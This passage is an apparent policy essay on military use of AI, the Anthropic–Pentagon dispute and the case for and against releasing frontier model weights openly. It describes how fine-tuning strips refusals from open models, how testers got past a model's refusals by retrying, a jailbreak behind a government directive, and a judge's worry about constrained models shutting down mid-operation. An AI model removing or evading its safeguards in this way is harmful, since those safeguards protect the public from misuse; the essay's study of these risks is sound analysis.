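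Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The department's formal letter was much narrower. As Amodei explained in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

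Anthropic stood to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. It told the court that the full set of government measures could reduce its revenue for 2026 alone by several billion dollars, far more than the agreement was worth. The measures penalised a company for restraint, whereas a taboo would penalise racing.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Altman said it included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater". Outsiders can't tell whether he is right without seeing the whole contract and how the department applies it.

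Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in support of Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but neither company publicly joined the refusal. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90% of the Department of War's classified AI work had left Anthropic by 10 September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon follow. The department therefore took a little over half a year to replace the supplier that had been first on its classified networks.

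*When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an article in Business Law Today (2026), likens the dispute to the one over Project Maven. But refusal had milder consequences for Google, which lost a contract that many of its employees hated. The government did not try to drive away its other customers.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in that case allows the department to exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. Lin found no good evidence that Anthropic would sabotage one, and concluded that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing it for criticising official policy. Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the date on the designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.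 Lin also struck down the ban on defence contractors' other dealings with the company.

In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case, after weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

This second law, passed in 2018, has a broader definition of risk. The majority held that a supplier needs no hostile motive to fall under it, because the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a copy of Claude running on the department's systems. But it trains each new version, and the majority thought it might build its own limits into one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Judge Gregory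 Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during an operation. The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deceptive acts of subversion and that openly enforcing a contract is not one. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the department's demands and risking the label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also calls the law, as the majority reads it, a potentially coercive tool. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the worry is reasonable because a company that expects this treatment may never set a limit.

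The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) treated the request as still pending on 20 November and predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Going into December, Anthropic was therefore shut out of the Pentagon's own work, but the California ruling protected it from the wider boycott.

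Neither court ordered Anthropic to supply anything, and Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another vendor. How severely a government may punish a company for refusing is still unsettled.

### Who should decide what an army may use?

The best reason for leaving these decisions to the government is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A supplier with a veto could also use it in ways Anthropic's supporters would dislike, for example by refusing to let its model help defend an ally. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

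But "lawful" covers many uses that voters and their representatives have never considered. Congress has not set detailed limits on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on them. "All lawful uses" therefore leaves much of the decision to the department that wants to use the weapons. A developer also knows much about how its model fails. The free-speech group FIRE (2026) and its allies also told the California court that the First Amendment protects a company's choices about safeguards.

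A company's right to refuse seems well founded, at least while the government has other suppliers. Its claim is weaker once an army depends on its model, because a new limit could disrupt operations. Anthropic's two limits were not new, however, and it offered to help with a handover. Ending the contract would have addressed most of the department's worry about control, but forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic does not seem to have made any operation safer. Congress could largely resolve the argument by writing limits into law, because those limits would bind every supplier and come from elected officials.

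### Why licence terms cannot do this for open-weight models

A developer can refuse only while it still has something to withhold. How much it has depends on where the model runs.

| How the customer gets the model | Can the developer see how it is used? | What can the developer do about a forbidden use? |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's own service | Usually | Block the request or close the account |
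| As a copy on a secure military network, as with Claude | No | Rely on the contract, or withhold the next version |
| As published weights | No | Sue, if it can find the user and a court with power over them |

Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Meta could not cut off Llama users in this way. In June 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research institute, described a tool called ChatBIT. They had trained a version of Llama 2 further on military dialogue so that it could answer military questions. Llama's terms already forbade military use. When the press reported on ChatBIT that November, Meta said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised. Three days later it announced the exception for American defence agencies.

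The episode is weak evidence that Llama strengthened China's army. The researchers described an experimental tool, nobody has shown that soldiers used it, and Llama 2 was already out of date. Chinese developers also publish capable models of their own. But the episode is good evidence that a licence alone can't keep a downloadable model out of military research. The researchers didn't need Meta's permission to download the model or its help to change it, so Meta never had an opportunity to refuse.

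In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) doubt that withholding weights does much for national security, because an adversary can train a model on a closed model's answers. They would rather keep military AI separate from commercial models and remove personal data from the commercial ones, since data that helps to target advertisements can also help an army find people. But copying a model through its answers takes time and many queries, and the developer may notice and close the accounts. Once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer refuse access to them.

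## Should the weights of frontier models be kept from open release?

The case for withholding weights is good for some frontier models but weak as a rule for all of them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back or control how people use the model. How much this matters depends on what the model can do and which models people can already download.

Even people who want strict limits on AI rarely defend a ban on all open models. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked a Canadian parliamentary committee whether anyone wanted open models that could help create a bioweapon, but also said developers should publish all the models they can that don't pose such risks (openparliament.ca). In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

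### From publication to harm

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early case for restraint. They accepted that open-source software had done much more good than harm, but expected that some AI models would soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

They argue first that releasing a model's weights can't be undone. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix the model or shut it down. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one.

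Anyone who has a model's weights can also undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this at OpenAI on the company's own open model. The model's refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with little loss of ability. Users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model to a harmless task.

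Once the weights are released, the developer can't see how the model is used, because people run copies on their own machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that the developer can't reliably label what those copies produce, so fake text and images become harder to trace. The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework with the developer Z.ai.

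Anyone can download openly released weights, but the largest models need expensive hardware to run, so a dangerous capability does not reach everyone at once. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August 2026, needs at least 217 gigabytes, which KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) called a brutal hurdle. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced groups to be the main source of misuse at the frontier. But one such group could remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

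All of this would apply equally to a harmless model. To justify withholding a model, its developer or a regulator also has to show that it could substantially help someone cause mass harm, and that this person couldn't get similar help elsewhere. Both depend on the model and on when the developer wants to publish it. The evidence also differs between dangers. Tse and colleagues leave out the risk of people losing control of AI because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

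### What openness is good for

Some safety research, such as studying how a model works internally, requires access to the weights, which closed services don't normally provide. With the weights, outsiders can also check a developer's claims more thoroughly and test a model with the same tools an attacker would use.

Open models can also help protect privacy, because a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to a supplier. Customers of a closed service have to trust a promise of confidentiality, as Ben Brooks, a former policy head at the open-model developer Stability AI, points out in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Users can also adapt open models to languages and professions that large companies neglect. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models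 and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

Open models also give customers an alternative when a supplier raises prices, changes its product or cuts them off. Defenders can use them to look for flaws in their own software without depending on a few companies. If AI becomes essential to most work, this independence will matter politically too. Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent their tools from a handful of firms.

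Brooks would therefore allow open release by default and restrict it only on strong evidence of a risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Those measures include blocking suspicious payments and controlling weapon ingredients. If necessary, governments could require outside testing before release and a written justification for publishing. Brooks argues that nobody would accept limits on groceries or electricity without specific evidence of harm.

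The comparison with groceries is weak, because a shop can recall contaminated food. *Beyond the Binary* argues that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, since by then the dangerous model would already be in circulation. Brooks is right, though, that predictions of catastrophe can't justify every restriction, or no new technology would be allowed. The disagreement is largely about who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is poor and a mistake would be permanent.

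Seger and colleagues think other arrangements could provide many of the benefits of open release, though they admit that these alternatives have shortcomings. A developer could give researchers and auditors special access, release a model in stages, or let the public have a say in how it is governed. Special access can work well for research, but the developer has to consent and may refuse its harshest critics. Such access is even less useful to a business or government that wants independence from the developer.

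### What has changed since 2023

When Meta's Llama 2 was one of the best-known open models, Seger and colleagues judged that AI had arguably not yet reached the most dangerous levels of ability. By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were no longer sure that their newest models fell short of those levels, at least in biology. Open models have since come within months of closed ones on some measures.

The companies that publish the strongest open models have changed. Meta was once the leading advocate of open models, but by August 2025 it had delayed its largest one and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that most capable open models are now Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and the latest Qwen and DeepSeek models. Most of the problem would therefore remain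 if American companies alone refused to publish.

Open release has also become an issue in the rivalry between the United States and China. After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, US officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Dozens of technology companies urged the US government not to restrict open models, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

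Developers have also begun to follow one of the 2023 recommendations by testing how dangerous a model could become after somebody modified it. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, published in August 2025, are a detailed example.

### Marginal risk and the gpt-oss study

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools. Like the moving baseline in the earlier biology example, it is a sensible measure of what withholding one model would achieve.

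Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had AI expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and, in biology, with three Chinese open models as well.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with open models |
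|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to look up | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
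| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked two questions before release. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both, though Wallace and colleagues accepted that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk.

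The study was a much more demanding test than measuring how often the released model refuses requests, but its comparisons were uneven. The researchers gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to the Chinese models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. On the other hand, their biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests and was never available to the public, so an attacker might have got less help from o3 than the comparison implies.

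The tests were also limited. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best open and closed models already scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on the test of practical biology knowledge. Nobody tested whether novices could do better laboratory work with the model's help. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio took part in some of the tests. The study gives fairly good evidence that gpt-oss added little in 2025, but it can't show that the next open model will add little too.

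### How small steps add up

Judging releases by their marginal risk can hide a growing danger, as it did with the three 4-point increases in that example. Having several developers can make this worse, because each release makes the marginal risk of the next one look smaller.

Suppose novices using today's open models complete a difficult laboratory task 10% of the time, and a rule blocks any release that would raise this rate by more than 5 percentage points. Company A has a model that would raise it to 13%, and company B has one that would raise it to 16%. If A releases its model first, each release adds 3 points and the rule allows both, but if A holds back, B's model adds 6 points and is blocked.

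After ten releases that each added 3 percentage points, novices would succeed 40% of the time. Yet every company could truthfully say that its own model had changed little, so it would be hard to stigmatise any of them. A company whose model failed the test could also publish a weaker version first and then try again. But if A held back, B would have to as well, as long as it followed the rule.

Comparing an open model only with closed ones can also understate its risk. A company may offer a dangerous capability through a service that refuses some requests and monitors the rest, but an equally capable open model would lack those protections. A few weeks before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. If it had asked only whether gpt-oss was weaker than its strongest closed system, it could have approved the release of a model above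 its own threshold for High capability.

OpenAI's High threshold avoids both problems because it stays fixed when somebody publishes another model. Wallace and colleagues wanted developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk because a series of releases could reach dangerous levels without any clear jump. They thought even small open models might eventually reach High capability. But a fixed limit loses much of its value once one developer ignores it.

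GLM-5.3 was a much larger step, scoring 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor. Z.ai's figures, which KIberblick reproduced, put it slightly ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws, but behind both at exploiting them. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights because these abilities had grown faster than expected. It published the weights on 28 August.

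Z.ai spent the two-week delay on extra safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The delay was a real concession from a company competing for users, but it gave software makers little time to fix the flaws GLM-5.3 could find. Users could probably also remove any refusals Z.ai had added during those two weeks. The licence requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service.

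### Does the norm protect whoever is ahead?

A norm against publishing weights is least burdensome for companies that never publish them. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) points out that Anthropic has released no open models and accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

Anthropic's proposal is milder than a ban. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing of all models, open or closed, before release. But even a neutral test can favour closed models, because their developers can rely on monitoring and account bans to pass it. Brooks made a similar complaint in AI Frontiers about laws that hold developers liable for what strangers do with their models. Opponents of restrictions have commercial interests too. Nvidia, which organised the letter against restrictions, sells chips to people who run open models. OpenAI and Google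 signed the letter only after their absence attracted attention.

The closest precedent between countries is the NPT, which lets five members keep nuclear weapons and denies them to the rest. In return, it promises members access to civilian nuclear technology and commits all of them, including the five, to negotiate towards disarmament. India refused to join partly because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and many members complain that the five have not kept their side of the bargain. Most members have stayed anyway, partly because the treaty gives them some assurance that their neighbours are not acquiring nuclear weapons.

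A norm against open release would formally be more equal, since it would bind anyone able to train a frontier model, but it would hurt open developers more than closed companies. Open developers would lose their main way of attracting users, while closed companies would keep their models and their income. Sharing the civilian benefits would also be harder, because AI's civilian uses are harder to separate from its harmful ones. Countries without their own frontier models would have to rely on a closed service, which the supplier can cut off, as Anthropic did to companies it linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

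China has the most to lose from a norm against open release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese labs as "the global default for open-weight AI". Open release lets them win foreign users who don't want to send data to China. It also means the labs don't have to run the models for every user themselves, which helps when American export controls limit their supply of chips.

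The Chinese government has presented this openness as a way to share AI's benefits. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and China published a plan for global AI governance that supported open-source development. An American proposal to end open release would therefore look to many in Beijing like an attempt to slow China down. Amodei has also called for measures to slow China's AI development, which makes that suspicion more plausible.

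China's position could still change. *Beyond the Binary* notes doubts about whether Beijing will keep allowing its companies to publish their best models if this conflicts with its strategic interests. Z.ai also says, in a framework written with Concordia AI, that developers should suspend the release of models that cross certain red lines. Its position is voluntary and doesn't commit the government or other Chinese developers.

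Supporters of limits reply that a rule can benefit the leading companies and still be justified. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, people in poorer countries would be among the victims, and free access to the model would not compensate them. They can also point out that a rule covering only models above an agreed level of danger would not restrict most open models. Seger and colleagues add that control of AI can be shared without open release, for example if governments give the public more say in how companies develop it.

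Hedlin instead wants the United States to build frontier open models. Both countries would then give up something comparable under a shared safety standard, and China would have less reason to see an American proposal as a pretext. Hedlin suggests that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet safety and performance targets. The plan would make a bargain fairer, but it would also put more powerful models into circulation, so it makes sense only if developers can build safeguards that last.

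The entrenchment objection is a strong argument against a taboo on openly releasing any frontier weights, but it is weaker against a narrow rule, especially if the rule also places serious duties on closed developers and is not written by the companies it would help.

### Norms short of a taboo

Researchers have proposed several norms that would permit open release under some conditions.

| | Tiered release | Fixed delay | Filtered training data |
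|---|---|---|---|
| **What does the developer have to do?** | Match the kind of release to the model's risk | Wait before publishing | Leave hazardous material out of training |
| **Can outsiders recognise a violation?** | Only if they can see the safety assessment | Usually, from the release dates | With difficulty, because most training data is secret |
| **What protection remains after release?** | Only what the developer built into the model | Defences that others prepared during the wait | Gaps in the model's knowledge |
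| **What do honest users lose?** | Free access to the riskiest models | Time | Help with the filtered subjects |

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that government AI safety institutes develop thresholds and tests for tiered release until formal international standards exist. To show what happens without them, it compares two models. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction, and kept the model closed. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. The higher scores don't prove that R1 was more dangerous, because general ability is a poor measure of weapons risk, but there was no shared standard for judging whether it was.

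Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones. Developers would publish a green model fully, release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and withhold a red one. They would set lower limits for open models than for closed ones, and assess what a skilled attacker could make a model do. They would also consider how well society could cope, so a release that was once too risky might become acceptable if DNA orders were screened better. Developers would still do much of the judging. Tse and colleagues present the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example to follow, but its maker helped to write the framework.

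A fixed delay would need less judgement. Some supporters of open source would accept a gap of a year or two behind the closed frontier, or a compulsory waiting period if open models caught up. Security researchers already follow a similar custom when they report a software flaw privately and publish it after a set time, often 90 days. While a new model's weights were withheld, defenders could use the model through its developer's service to find and repair weaknesses. A fixed length would also stop officials or competitors from extending the delay indefinitely.

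Delaying open release is more useful against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. A software company can often repair a flaw in days or weeks, but a country may need years to improve its hospitals and vaccine production. Delay also doesn't help against a danger that defenders have no way to reduce.

Developers can filter training data to make the published model itself less dangerous. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) listed terms from dual-use biology research and removed training documents that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a final, shorter stage. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text) and compared them with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering took less than 1%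 of the computing power used for training, even when a second program was used to avoid removing harmless documents.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. They did no better than chance on hazardous biology in one test format that prevented them from comparing possible answers. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens of text. The filtering withstood this, while earlier protections had failed after less than a tenth as much training.

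This is the most promising evidence so far for a safeguard that still works after a model's weights are released, but O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training and that a determined attacker could train for longer. Good training material might be harder to get, since the text collection they used and similar ones, together with their test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to produce. Filtered models could also use hazardous information when someone supplied it, though anyone who already has the information has less need of the model. The experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show what a novice could achieve with a filtered frontier model.

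Lightly filtering training data may achieve very little. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology collections, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

Later work has tried to make the effects of filtering last longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression of medical knowledge during training. In a model with 1 billion parameters, restoring that knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. It is uncertain whether such methods work on frontier models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering worked better on larger models, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model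 Risk Management* (2026) raises the question of whether more capable models might infer dangerous facts from harmless text that passes the filter.

Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A developer can remove papers on making viruses more infectious and keep most of medicine, but attackers and defenders of computer networks need much the same knowledge. A model that couldn't recognise an attack would be little use to a security team. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a company with a closed model could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. An open developer could similarly publish the filtered weights and keep the full version on its own servers.

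A government could use the same data filtering to keep models from learning about a massacre or a banned religion. *Position* (2026) warns that people can use filtering to suppress any information they dislike, and that filtering public data can affect other developers' models without their knowledge. A safety norm would therefore need a short, public list of subjects to filter and some outside check on what developers had removed.

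With such a list, filtering could extend the taboo on biological weapons, because governments would only ask developers to keep detailed help with those weapons out of the models they publish.

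## Can limits on release be enforced when copying is cheap?

Limits on release can probably delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but they are unlikely to prevent it permanently, because a single release is enough to defeat them. Governments and companies can also impose controls at other points, from the sale of chips to the rental of servers, but people can get around all of these, and some are useless once a model's weights are public.

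### The weakest link

Suppose n developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each independently keeps the norm against doing so with probability p. The probability that all of them keep it is pⁿ. If p is 95%, that is about 60% for 10 developers and 36% for 20. For 10 developers to have a 90% chance of all holding back, p would have to be about 99%. If 95% is instead each developer's chance of keeping the norm for one year, 10 developers have only a 21% chance of going three years without a release.

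Real developers do not decide independently, and this sometimes helps the norm survive. Developers in the same country answer to the same government. If only two governments mattered, and each had a 95% chance of holding back all its developers, the norm would have about a 90% chance of surviving, however many developers there were. Companies also watch each other, so a refusal by a respected one may encourage the rest to refuse.

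A government can encourage all its developers to release their models' weights at once. When most companies hold back, releasing weights becomes more attractive to the others, because they win every customer who wants an open model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving weights away and selling the products around them, which would be more profitable if American open models disappeared. After one company releases its weights, the others have less reason to hold back, and the norm may be weaker when the next, more dangerous generation of models arrives.

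Only a few developers can build a model with a new capability at first, but more can do so as costs fall. A norm against publishing such a model is therefore most likely to hold in the first months after the capability appears.

### How far behind are open models?

The length of that early period depends partly on the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI's earlier tests found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

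The new study tested two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest required at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

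AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks without human help. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it came out.

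The open models were cheaper to use. A full-length run on the network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Safeguards made little difference. V4-Pro refused some of the short tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it has only a small set of networks and they contain no active defenders. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. The study covers only hacking, so the lag in biology could be quite different. It also can't be used to predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought a sharp jump in hacking ability in April 2026.

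Later that July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to be released. CAISI (2026) reported that K3 was well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 averaged step 11 and the American models 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven.

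K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models gained it for about half of the 41 flaws.

K3's lead among open models lasted about a month, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3 at the end of August. Z.ai itself reported the new model's much higher ExploitBench score, but its figure for GLM-5.2 agrees with CAISI's. GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Claude Fable 5 at finding flaws, less than three months after Anthropic released that model in early June. The lag was longer for exploiting the flaws.

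### Seven points of control

Governments and companies can try to lengthen the lag, or limit the harm after it ends, at seven points.

| Point of control | Who can act | What it stops | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | The United States and the few other countries whose companies make advanced chips or the machines for producing them | Training and running the largest models in countries denied the chips | Smuggling, rented data centres abroad, chips made at home |
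| **Training runs** | Governments, using reports from developers and cloud companies | Secret development of very large models | Better methods that need less computing |
| **Stolen weights** | Developers and security services | Rivals or criminals obtaining a closed model whole | Insiders, hackers, careless partners |
| **Training on a model's outputs** | Developers of closed models | Cheap imitation | Fake accounts, resellers, answers already online |
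| **Publication** | Developers, their governments, download sites | Permanent release to everyone | One developer outside the rules, anonymous uploads |
| **Hosting** | Companies that run models for others | Easy access for people without powerful hardware | Private machines, hosts in other countries |
| **Large-scale use** | Cloud companies, banks and others whose services attackers need | Attacks that use thousands of copies of a model | Small attacks, or large ones split between accounts |

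Chips are the easiest to count, because they are physical objects and few companies make the best ones, but they can still be diverted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it.

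Governments can require developers to report large training runs. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would have applied above 10²⁶ computing operations, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains. But DeepSeek used about a thirtieth of that to train V3, the basis of its R1 model. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the performance of today's 10²⁶-operation model in two years with an eighth of the computing, and would not have to report the training run.

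Good security protects weights that a developer wants to keep private, but a single careless or dishonest recipient can undo it. In February 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted the weights where anyone could download them.

Rivals can copy part of a model's ability without stealing the model, by training their own on its answers. Anthropic can close fraudulent accounts like the 24,000 it traced to three Chinese companies, but by then it has already supplied the answers. If a rival then publishes the weights of its own model, some of the closed model's ability becomes public even though the closed model's developer never released its weights.

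Once a model is published, no single decision can keep it from spreading freely. Download sites could refuse to carry a dangerous model, but developers can release one without them. The French company Mistral released its first model in 2023 through a file-sharing link, which let users pass copies directly to each other.

Once a model's weights are public, hosting companies become more important. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers pay more attention to the firms that provide access to models and abandon export controls that do not work. Focusing on hosts makes sense for the largest open models, because most people have to rent access to them. A host can refuse suspicious requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. But it has no power over a criminal group with its own servers, and a host in another country may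 do neither.

Finally, a cloud company might notice a customer who suddenly starts 10,000 copies of a model, but many attackers would need fewer. At AISI's prices, a hundred full-length attacks on its simulated network would cost about $4,600 with GLM-5.2 and $119 with V4-Pro, too little to stand out to a cloud company.

### Why export law struggles with published weights

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). They work best when an exporter can tell the government who will receive an item and how they will use it. A developer that publishes weights cannot do this, because it doesn't know who will download them or who will receive further copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.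 Chips and closed weights are better candidates for control than weights that anyone can download.

American export rules also generally exempt published software and information. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the export of some closed model weights but exempted published ones. A company could have needed a licence to send its weights to a single data centre abroad, but not to post them online for anyone to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes its title from this gap. The rule also did not cover closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have reduced the number of models it controlled. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

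The government could remove the exemption for published weights, but Just Security, an online law journal, has published an argument against doing so. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. The requirement also would not bind a Chinese developer using no American technology.

Limits on release also face a constitutional problem in the United States. In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. The programmer Phil Zimmermann had his encryption program's code printed as a book, which people could legally take abroad and scan. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption code was protected speech, but the government relaxed its rules before any higher court settled the matter.

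Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights, like source code, count as speech. The case for weights seems weaker because nobody can read them to learn what they express. Vagle would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. In older film censorship cases, such protections included quick decisions and prompt court review.

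### What the June directive showed

The US government has much more power over closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States and even if that person worked for Anthropic. According to Techdirt, the government acted after Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, alerted it to a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone the same day.

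*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) treats the controls as unprecedented. It is unclear whether access to a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers receive only answers.

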